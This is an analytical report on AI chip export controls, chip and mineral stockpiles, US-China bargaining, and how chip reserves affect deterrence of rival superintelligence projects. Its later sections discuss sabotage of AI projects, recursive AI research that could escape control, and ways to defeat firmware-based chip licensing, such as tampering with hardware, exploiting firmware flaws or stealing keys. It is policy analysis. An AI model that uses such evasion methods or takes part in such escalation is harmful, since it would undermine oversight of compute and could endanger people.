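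Rented computing power abroad can make a reserve last longer. Suppose a Chinese firm keeps 300,000 chips in storage and rents another 200,000 in Malaysia. If it loses access to the rented chips, it has to install two-thirds of its reserve to keep the same computing power. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lawler had told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not cover such access.

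BIS (2026) says the new rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to supply AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would need about two years to repeat GPT-4's training run.

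The rule covers some chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian company bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent more than the limit to a Chinese firm, that change of use needs a licence. BIS also now requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Nvidia loses some sales because of these requirements, and data-centre operators have more paperwork because they must identify the companies that use their chips.

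Chinese firms may be able to get around the limit by spreading their rentals across unconnected data centres. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one, but unconnected sites seem to count separately. A firm that rented 700 H100s at each of 50 such sites would have 35,000. It would struggle to train one large model on them, but it could run many copies of a finished model.

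Enforcement could also be difficult. Under the rule, a data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence after the 90 days may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that plan to expand but weak for those that already have all the chips they want.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Governments could require each chip to get regular permission to run, so that stockpiled chips would stop working if permission were withheld. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to add this requirement to existing chip models through firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

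A regulator would send the owner a small licence file for each chip, allowing a fixed number of clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's work). Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The firmware works as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's memory.
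2. It checks that the licence is for this particular chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence already used, and that the allowance is reasonable. It also checks the regulator's cryptographic signature, which nobody can forge without the regulator's secret key.
3. If no licence passes these checks, the chip refuses to compute. If one does, the firmware permanently records its number and adds the cycles to the allowance.
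4. The firmware subtracts cycles as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and the firmware looks for another licence.

The design relies on several hardware security features. The chip must reject firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed, or the owner could install a version without the licence check. It must also reject older signed versions, which lack the check. It needs memory that the owner can't rewrite, so that nobody can use a licence twice. Petrie concludes from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 appears to have these features, but the documentation doesn't include the amount of secure memory that is free.

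A chip's free memory limits how often the regulator can renew its licence, because the most secure way to record a used licence is in memory that can be written only once. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits that has to last five years needs licences of at least two and a half weeks each. With 20 spare bits, each licence would have to last three months, so the chip could keep running for up to three months after the regulator stopped renewing its licence.

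Owners could still attack the hardware, for example by tampering with the wires that carry the cycle count. Petrie expects such attacks to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips and perhaps to require expensive equipment. That might deter a company, but a government under embargo could decide the attacks were still worthwhile. Software flaws are a greater danger because a single flaw in a signed version of the firmware could free every chip that still accepts that version. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could also write licences for all of the chips.

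A buyer could also stockpile licences. Petrie's licences count cycles rather than days, so they don't run out while a chip is in storage. A firm with 100,000 stored chips and a one-week licence for each could run about 1,900 of them at a time for a year. To limit this, the regulator could demand cryptographic proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing it new ones.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that manufacturers could deploy the firmware within a year, including on chips they had already sold. But the owners of those chips would have to install it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These measures might persuade a cloud company in Singapore that wants more Nvidia chips, but they would do little to persuade a Chinese firm that holds smuggled chips or expects a permanent ban. Most chips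 already in China would therefore keep running without licences, and news of the change would give buyers a reason to stock up on unlicensed chips while they were still available.

Licensing would also make the chips less attractive to buyers. A buyer whose chips stop working soon after a cut-off has almost no cover time and would have to make larger concessions. Beijing already limits H200 imports partly because Washington could cut off the supply, and it would have more to fear from a chip that Washington could switch off. Licensing could appeal to manufacturers because governments might let them sell licensed chips to customers they would otherwise have to refuse.

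### Bills to track chips

Congress is considering a less drastic measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to be covered by a security mechanism that helps detect smuggling. The mechanism could be inspections of the buyer's site or signals from the chip that show its location. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

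Tracking would make smuggling riskier and so reduce the supply that reaches China after a ban. It would not affect a legal stockpile, because chips that Alibaba or Tencent bought under licence are where they are supposed to be. A chip in storage also can't respond to a signal. The bill would require reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but officials would still have to find out whether a chip that doesn't respond was smuggled, broken or just switched off.

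The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

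The Chip Security Act's deadlines have become longer since the bill was introduced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original deadlines with those in the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
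| Sellers must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Officials finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |

The Commerce Department could then take up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, or it could decide not to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, smugglers could have until December 2027 to buy chips that lack even the basic mechanism. The requirement applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover chips that stay where they are.

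Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date can move chips out before the inspectors arrive, or bring back chips that were elsewhere. Random inspections would be harder to evade.

In July 2026, the Senate was set to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). A Senate proposal would also let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Rehman reports that negotiations over the Chip Security Act were still under way on 18 November, with the final text of the defence bill expected in December.

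### Selling older chips to keep the buyer dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a total ban on chip sales to China would push the country to expand its own chip industry. He says Chinese customers will remain dependent on American technology if American companies can compete there. Members of the Trump administration support this argument, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang accepts that national security requires some limits. He also has a financial interest, having described China's AI market in 2025 as worth $50 billion.

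Huang's position has one clear advantage for a government that wants leverage, because a government can only threaten to stop sales that are taking place or that the buyer expects. But the buyer keeps the chips it has already bought. Suppose the government allows sales of 500,000 chips a year for two years and then threatens to stop them for a year. It has let the buyer acquire a million chips in order to be able to withhold half a million. That makes sense only if the sales also hold back the buyer's own chip industry, or if the government can win a concession worth more to it than the computing power the buyer gained.

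Critics think the United States should not make that trade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). According to Hendrix's transcript of the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him do so.

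Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for H200s, and press reports put the limit for each at either 75,000 or 100,000 chips. If every buyer received its full allotment, together they would gain between 750,000 and a million H100-equivalents, roughly Huawei's estimated output for 2026, at a much lower price than smugglers charge. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require buyers to screen remote users, and sellers to have every shipment tested and to list remote users in China and several other countries. These conditions cover who uses the chips and what the chips can do, but not how many a buyer keeps in storage.

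There is little sign so far that H200 sales would hold back Huawei, which was short of memory rather than customers in 2026. Beijing also protects Huawei's market by limiting imports, whatever Washington allows. The effect could be larger over several years. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Tao in Global Times, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to Chinese chips. But another analyst in the same article says Chinese processors can already handle many inference tasks, so part of that move may happen even if sales continue. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in presenting China as able to manage without Nvidia.

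To limit stockpiling, the sanctioning side could license chips in small batches, each no larger than the buyer could install right away. The buyer would gain computing power but have few spares, and the sanctioning side could refuse the next batch at any time. However, buyers who had to worry about every batch would have more reason to switch to Huawei, which Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wants to prevent.

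Nvidia wasted some of this leverage when it halted shipments in November. The company announced the halt during the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, and the acting chief executive did not explain it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the halt lasted, China would lose a source of chips even though Washington had not publicly demanded anything in return. The loss would be small as long as Beijing let in so few of these chips.

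### Are chip controls a poor bargaining tool?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It argues that chips will not remain a chokepoint because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms need less computing power, and smaller models become more valuable as more people use them for particular tasks. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite US export controls.

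If this is right, an embargo harms the target less, and the sender can demand less. In the earlier example of a year's embargo, better algorithms and smuggling might halve the target's monthly loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. If they did, a target with no reserve would concede $18 billion instead of $48 billion, and the reserve needed to defeat the threat would fall from 9.6 months to 7.2.

Chatham House also objects to Washington's policy changes, which make it hard for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The changes weaken Washington's bargaining position too, because a Chinese firm that remembers how soon Washington approved the H20 again may wait out the next ban.

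Defenders of the controls reply that chips still matter and the American lead depends on them. According to ABC News, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the technological lead over China, and that this lead "has to be sustained". Some Chinese experts also expect the shortage to matter. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told Tao that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for some time because large training clusters cost so much. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power. Better algorithms don't remove that disadvantage, because American developers can use them too.

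These replies defend the controls as a way to slow China down, not to win concessions. Whether the controls are useful in bargaining matters a great deal to an administration that wants to trade access to chips for something such as supplies of rare earths, but hardly matters to someone who shares Amodei's view and would not sell the chips in return for a concession.

Chatham House proposes keeping export controls and adding other measures, including limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on the use of advanced models, and identity checks on cloud customers. BIS has since introduced some of these identity checks through its remote-access rule. Buyers can't stockpile cloud access as they can chips, because the supplier can end it at once. But a customer blocked in one country can look for a supplier in another, so Chatham House thinks such controls will work only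 if allied governments adopt them together.

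## Can the United States stockpile against the loss of Taiwan's chips or China's minerals?

If China stopped selling minerals to the United States, a stockpile could cover the loss for a few weeks or months. A comparable reserve of AI chips would cost far more to keep because stored chips lose value quickly. The new US mineral reserve, Project Vault, is meant to hold 60 days of supply, but it was still choosing its first customers in October 2026.

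### Dependence in both directions

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a supplier with 90% of a market contributes 8,100 by itself. Advanced chip packaging, which TSMC dominates, and rare-earth processing, which China dominates, both score 8,100. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for the strongest permanent magnets, among other products.

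The index doesn't measure how quickly buyers could develop another source. Gallium production scores about 9,800, but gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, and Akimitsu concludes that China's dominance comes from its processing plants rather than its geology. A gallium reserve therefore only has to last until other countries build their own plants.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would stop

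The Hoover Institution considers three ways the United States could lose access to Taiwan's chips: a Chinese blockade, a war on or around the island, and a natural disaster. A blockade might stop the factories before it stopped deliveries, because finished chips are light enough to export by air, while Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel by sea. Production could restart when the blockade ended, but a war could destroy the factories, and replacing them would take years.

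Either would stop most production of new accelerators, including many with parts made elsewhere. Chips made in Arizona often still go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. South Korean firms could keep making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but few plants outside Taiwan could attach it to logic dies. American firms would therefore need to stockpile finished accelerators, because they could make little use of separate dies and memory like those Huawei has stored.

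Accelerators already in data centres would keep running, so the first loss would be growth in computing power. American companies would also keep their lead over Chinese ones for years, because Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia.

American AI companies don't publish how many weeks' supply of uninstalled accelerators they hold. The supply is probably small, because a chip in storage earns nothing. The best-known inventory figure is for other kinds of chips. The National Interest's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors* cites a Commerce Department survey from the shortage of the early 2020s. The survey found that American manufacturers had only five days' worth of the chips they needed, down from about 40 days three years earlier. Car factories nearly shut down as a result.

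A deliberate reserve of accelerators would be expensive. Suppose American companies install four million a year at $30,000 each (both invented figures). Sixty days' supply would be about 660,000 chips and cost $20 billion. If each chip had eight stacks of HBM, like Nvidia's Blackwell, the reserve would also keep more than five million stacks out of use during a memory shortage. A stack cost Chinese firms roughly $150 in 2024, but by 2026 a newer type cost about $4,000 in Shenzhen. American firms can buy legally and should pay much less.

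### The exchange of 2025

In early April 2025 China began requiring licences to export certain rare earths and magnets, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Washington told Nvidia a few days later that it needed a licence for the H20, so the Chinese controls can't have been a response to that decision. The controls quickly hurt American industry. CSIS's *Project Vault* reports that a rare-earth shortage forced Ford to stop making its Explorer model that year.

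| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs; requires a licence for the H20 | Requires licences for certain rare earths and magnets |
| June–August | Drops its licence requirement for chip-design software in July; allows H20 sales again | Agrees in June to resume licensing rare earths and magnets |
| September | Extends its blacklist to affiliates of certain listed firms | Tells large technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips |
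| October, before the truce | Threatens an extra 100% tariff | Widens its rare-earth controls |
| Truce of 30 October | Pauses the affiliates rule and drops the tariff threat | Pauses the October controls and promises general licences |

The two governments clearly linked chip-design software to magnets, since BIS dropped its restriction on the software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports. The evidence that they also linked the H20 to magnets comes mainly from American officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters in July that Washington had made renewed sales of the chip part of the magnet deal. But Nvidia was also pressing for the sales, and the government later secured 15% of the proceeds, so magnets may not have been the only reason Washington allowed them.

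China's October controls covered additional rare earths, certain industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Three weeks later, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in South Korea. The White House said that China would suspend the October measures and end its investigations of American chip companies, Fortune (2025) reported. China would also issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. According to the South China Morning Post, this would in effect remove controls dating from April 2025 and earlier.

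In return, the United States paused the affiliates rule for a year, along with measures against China's shipping industry, according to EY (2025). Most of what the United States gave up was therefore a month-old rule and a tariff it had not yet imposed. China gave up its newest controls too, but it also eased older ones that had already disrupted American factories.

Most of the detail comes from Washington. China's commerce ministry issued only a high-level statement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The governments' later actions are better evidence that they had linked their concessions. In November 2026 China extended its pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that BIS extended its pause on the affiliates rule to the same date.

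The link to advanced AI chips is weaker. The published terms left the American performance limits in place. Less than six weeks after the truce, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, but that decision wasn't among the terms.

### Project Vault

Trump announced Project Vault, a mineral reserve, in February 2026 and alluded to the previous year's rare-earth shortage as the reason for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Unveils $12 Billion Mineral Reserve With Record Ex-Im Loan* (2026). The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), a government lender, is providing up to $10 billion, and private investors are providing about $2 billion. VaultCo, a private company, runs the reserve for civilian manufacturers. The military already has the National Defense Stockpile, which dates from 1939.

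According to CSIS, manufacturers choose which minerals they want in the reserve, in what grades and amounts, and pay a fee for access during a shortage. They also cover storage and interest, though they mostly don't have to pay for these until they withdraw material. A manufacturer can use some of its minerals each year if it replaces them, which keeps the stock fresh. The members agree in advance on the conditions for releasing minerals in a crisis, so the reserve should avoid the political hoarding that critics blame for the poor record of America's oil reserve.

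All 60 minerals on the government's critical list are eligible for Project Vault. Wood Mackenzie's *Trump administration's US$12bn Project Vault offers short-term supply buffer* counts 44 designated minerals and estimates that $12 billion, spread proportionally across them, would cover about 45 days of demand. Covering a year-long cut-off at the same prices would cost about $97 billion.

*Project Vault*, an analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, cites an estimate that a 60-day supply of copper would cost $4.9 billion, or about 40% of the budget. China doesn't dominate the supply of copper, so the United States has less need to store it. Leaving copper out would let the same money buy about 65 days of the other minerals instead of 45.

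Wood Mackenzie's figure of 45 days is for a full reserve, and VaultCo had barely begun to fill it. In mid-October, 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026) reported that the company was still selecting a first group of just over a dozen manufacturers for loans of up to $1 billion, and was in talks with more than 70 buyers and suppliers.

Reports also disagree about who is paying. *Demand-led Reserves* (Woolcott, 2026) says that the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria have each committed $500 million. But *Glencore to help build US minerals stockpile with $500M government financing* (Jamasmie, 2026) describes Glencore's $500 million as a commitment from EXIM. If Jamasmie is right, private companies are taking less of the risk than Woolcott's account suggests. EXIM's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

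To fill the reserve quickly, VaultCo will have to buy some minerals from China, because other countries don't yet produce enough of them. The truce keeps Chinese exports flowing, but China could limit each buyer to its normal use, much as BIS caps H200 shipments. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that buying from China also undercuts another of the project's aims, giving mines and refineries elsewhere a dependable customer. Buying from those producers would cost more and fill the reserve more slowly.

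Minerals are also of little use without plants to process them. A carmaker with a year's supply of rare-earth ore still needs someone to refine it and turn it into magnets. According to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026), the Aerospace Industries Association told the Financial Times that few manufacturers outside China can make, at scale, the specialised magnets that weapons need. The association also fears that Project Vault will compete with its members for scarce metals. EXIM rejects this and calls the reserve a "shock absorber". Wood Mackenzie expects the purchases to be below 1% of world demand for most metals but up to 3% in smaller markets such as antimony, so the association's fear is more plausible in those markets.

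### Allied reserves

The G7 countries promised in June 2026 to expand their stockpiles and cooperate on using them, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *International Coordination of Critical Mineral Reserves* (2026). The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India have all announced or started reserves. Australia's government promised A$1.2 billion for its reserve in April 2025. Project Vault is starting with American manufacturers but is open to wider allied involvement.

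The Climate Leadership Council wants an international board to coordinate these programmes. Countries that buy separately bid up the price of the same scarce metals. Each may also store too little because it benefits from its neighbours' stocks, as in Nichols and Zeckhauser's model. Shared purchasing would help with both problems. The council argues that a joint reserve would also deter China, because no single act of coercion could exhaust it. But governments would have to share their minerals during a shortage, when their own factories would need them.

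### Could the government store chips too?

In 2023 the Hoover Institution judged that American industry uses far too many kinds of chips to stockpile them like oil, but it saw some promise in a smaller "smart" reserve. In *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group*, Newkirk (2025) proposes a reserve built around a common design standard for basic chips. If many manufacturers used the same designs, a government could store fewer kinds, and chips that one company didn't need could go to another.

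Variety is less of a problem for AI accelerators, because Nvidia dominates the market with a handful of models. But accelerators become outdated quickly, which is a larger problem. If an accelerator's value follows its processing power relative to a new one, the $20 billion reserve in the earlier example would lose about 38% of its value, or roughly $7.5 billion, in a year. By comparison, Project Vault's running costs, including warehousing, insurance and interest, may exceed $1 billion a year, or about 8% of its $12 billion stock. Some refined minerals also deteriorate, but a manufacturer can use the old material and replace it with little loss.

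Replacing old chips with new ones would not solve the problem in the same way. If a company always kept 60 days' worth of accelerators in storage and installed the oldest first, each one would be installed two months late. The company's developers would always be two months behind where they could have been, to avoid a two-month interruption that might never happen.

A government could instead pay cloud companies now for the right to take over some of their working chips in an emergency. The chips would earn money until then, and the government could move them to military or scientific work if Taiwan's factories stopped. This would protect the most important users, but other users would lose computing power, and the country would have no more chips than before.

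Neither arrangement would help for long if a war destroyed TSMC's factories. The Hoover Institution recommends having some chip production outside Taiwan that the industry could expand after a disaster. Packaging plants would be especially valuable, because without them the United States can't finish many of the chips it already makes in Arizona.

### If both sides use the truce to stock up

The truce lasts partly because breaking it would be expensive for both countries. Reserves make both countries safer from threats, but also more willing to break it. Suppose each would lose $10 billion for every month without the other's goods, and a break would last a year. Without reserves, each would lose $120 billion, so a government that expected to gain $50 billion from breaking the truce, perhaps by winning new concessions or protecting its own industry, would keep it. If both countries had nine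 months of reserves, each would lose only $30 billion, and the same government would break the truce.

If only one country builds a reserve, it can threaten the other at less risk to itself. A country that sees its rival's reserve growing may also decide to use its leverage before the reserve weakens it further. China has little reason to do so over a 45-day supply of minerals, most of which VaultCo hasn't bought. It would have more reason if the United States and its allies were about to complete a reserve that could last years.

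Minerals also stay useful in storage for longer than chips do. A tonne of gallium that VaultCo buys in 2026 will meet the same need in 2029, but China's stored Nvidia chips will be far behind new ones by then. Storing minerals can therefore reduce American dependence for longer than storing chips can reduce China's. Still, China's own chip industry would protect it better than a stockpile, as new mineral-processing plants would for the United States. Both need years to grow, and a truce gives them that time.

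By late 2026 the governments were extending the truce by only two months at a time. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that a proposed $60 billion package of tariff cuts was still unfinished. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they remained divided over AI chips and export controls. BIS had made its rule on remote access public three days before the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs as one of the main strains on relations.

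In October, China also published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it may ban or restrict, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The list includes some chip designs and methods of making polysilicon for solar panels, and a mineral reserve would not protect against losing access to these. The draft also covers AI models with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If a developer has already released such a model for download, foreign companies can save a copy at almost no cost before the rules take effect.

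## What do stockpiles do to threats meant to stop a rival's superintelligence project?

An embargo can't stop a rival from building superintelligence if the rival has stored enough chips to finish the project. A government that had counted on the embargo would then have to consider cyberattacks or force, or accept the result. Writers on AI deterrence have said little about chip reserves, so the effect of reserves must mostly be inferred from arguments about sabotage and about hardened data centres and other ways to protect a project.

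### How MAIM works

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in almost every kind of thinking. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build it alone, and that a state would sabotage any such project it expected to threaten its survival. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds.

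Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the argument assumes the first country with superintelligence could use it to build even more powerful AI and to improve its cyber weapons and defences. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. A country that started one might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or lose control of what it built. They propose treating recursion as a red line, a step that would provoke sabotage. They also want rivals to discuss their limits, allow inspections and start with milder measures.

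Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims, with China as the state that feels threatened, and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
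- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development. The percentages are one researcher's judgement. Delaney notes that the same logic applies if the two countries swap roles.

### Where a cut-off fits on the ladder

MAIM's supporters imagine a series of increasingly severe measures. The table lists the six that Delaney gives and adds a supply cut-off. Delaney doesn't discuss stockpiles, so the right-hand column is an inference from what each measure would damage.

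| Measure | Would stored chips help the target? |
|---|---|
| Cutting off the supply of chips | Yes, until they run out |
| Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres | Only if the attack destroys chips |
| Covert sabotage, such as cutting cables or grid connections | Only if the attack destroys chips |
| Frequent assassinations of leading researchers | No |
| Missile strikes on data centres and the power grid | Partly, if the target still has buildings and electricity for them |
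| Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure | Very little |
| High-altitude nuclear explosions that destroy electronics | Very little |

Delaney leaves sanctions and export controls off the list and describes them as pressure "not directly related to AI". That description fits a freeze on bank accounts better than a chip embargo, which deprives the project of something it needs. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes denial, which makes an unwanted action more likely to fail, from punishment, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. Its example of punishment is economic sanctions, but a chip embargo is mainly denial. A reserve can therefore defeat the embargo by letting the project continue.

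Cutting off supplies should be the mildest step in escalation for the United States, which already withholds export licences in peacetime and can reverse its decisions. China has no equally mild way to stop an American project. It could withhold minerals, but that would affect American developers slowly. To stop most deliveries of new accelerators, it would have to blockade Taiwan, which would be far more dangerous than a cyberattack.

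### Can the reserve outlast the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". Such a cut-off cannot stop a project whose reserve is large enough to sustain the required scale until the project is finished.

If *T* is smaller than *P*, the project runs until its reserve is gone and then waits for supplies. In the simplest case, it makes no progress while it waits, so if a cut-off lasts *D* months and *D* is larger than *T*, the project is delayed by *D* − *T* months. The table shows a 12-month project facing an 18-month cut-off.

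| Reserve (months) | Delay (months) | Project finishes in month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 26 |
| 8 | 10 | 22 |
| 11 | 7 | 19 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |

Each of the first 11 months of reserve shortens the delay by one month, but the twelfth removes the remaining seven. A sender that underestimates the reserve by one month could therefore expect a seven-month delay and cause none. Threatening a longer embargo wouldn't help, because a project with enough chips of its own to finish in 12 months would finish on time whether the embargo lasted 18 months or ten years. In the bargaining model for ordinary embargoes, however, a patient sender could overcome a reserve by keeping the embargo in place longer.

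### Projects that need more chips every month

A real project's installed chips would keep working after its spares ran out, so the reserve mainly has to cover growth. A project that runs *F* chips, and whose needs double every *d* months, requires a reserve of

*R* = *F* × (2^(*P*/*d*) − 1)

chips to finish without new supplies, ignoring failures.

A project with one million working chips and 1.2 million in reserve could add 100,000 chips a month for 12 months. If the number of chips it needed doubled every six months, the reserve would last less than seven months.

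| Chips the project needs | Reserve for a 12-month project | Reserve for a 24-month project | How long 1.2 million spares last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one million, with 3% failing a year | 30,000 | 60,000 | 40 years |
| 100,000 more each month | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 12 months |
| Twice as many every ten months | 1.3 million | 4.3 million | 11 months |
| Twice as many every six months | 3 million | 15 million | 7 months |

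Domestic production reduces these figures. If the project could use all of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, and its own chips were H100s, the 12-month reserve in the second row would fall from 1.2 million to 320,000. Better software would reduce these figures further.

Nobody knows how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence (*P*). Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, but their critic David Abecassis thinks it could take days to weeks. If it takes only days to weeks, a cut-off imposed once the recursion starts would come too late to stop even a project with no reserve. If it takes two years and the project's needs double every six months, hardly any reserve would be large enough. A reserve therefore matters most for a project that needs between a few months and about a year.

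The sender can lengthen *P* by acting earlier. MIRI recommends red lines well before recursion, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres. If needs double every six months, a project six months from finishing requires a reserve as large as its working fleet, and one 24 months away requires a reserve 15 times as large as its fleet. A sender that suspects a large reserve therefore has reason to impose its embargo early, when it knows least about what the project will achieve.

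### Would a reserve push the sender towards force?

A reserve could make a crisis more violent if it defeats the embargo and the sender turns to harsher measures. The sender could also do nothing, depending on how much it would lose by attacking. Suppose that preventing the project is worth 100 to the sender, and that it loses 10 by imposing an embargo. A reserve cuts the embargo's chance of success from 60% to 5%, while a cyberattack has a 50% chance either way. The table shows the sender's average gain from each option.

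| Option | No reserve, attack costs 30 | Reserve, attack costs 30 | Reserve, attack costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 50 | −5 | −5 |
| Cyberattack | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A stockpile leads a rival to launch a cyberattack on the superintelligence project if the downsides for the attacker are fairly small, and to accept the project if they are large. These downsides include the risk of retaliation, which is hard to estimate but probably rises steeply as attacks become more severe. Delaney thinks cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, while missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour.

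Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the think tank RAND, argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't end the two countries' vulnerability to each other's nuclear forces. A country whose embargo had failed would therefore probably try a cyberattack before considering missile strikes.

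Cyberattacks might also fail to stop a project. MIRI expects them mostly to delay it, because developers can restore the last undamaged copy of a model. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI stresses that this is a small sample, but if it is representative, a country determined to stop a rival's project would face pressure to escalate further.

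The US has so far responded to Chinese stockpiling with more controls. But as far as outsiders can tell, those stockpiles served ordinary commercial AI, so this is weak evidence of what a government would do if it feared for its survival. If chips needed regular licences to keep running, the government imposing the controls would have another nonviolent option, because it could also disable stockpiled chips by withholding licences.

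### Who runs out of time first?

A reserve delays the harm from an embargo, which gives both governments time to negotiate. Delaney similarly argues that if China started with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, the two countries could still reach a settlement before an all-out war.

The extra time favors the target, because a large enough reserve shifts the deadline to the sender. If a project needs 12 months and the target's reserve lasts eight, the target has to reach a deal by the eighth month or the project stalls, while the sender can wait. If the reserve lasts 14 months, the project can finish, so the sender has to reach a deal or attack before the twelfth.

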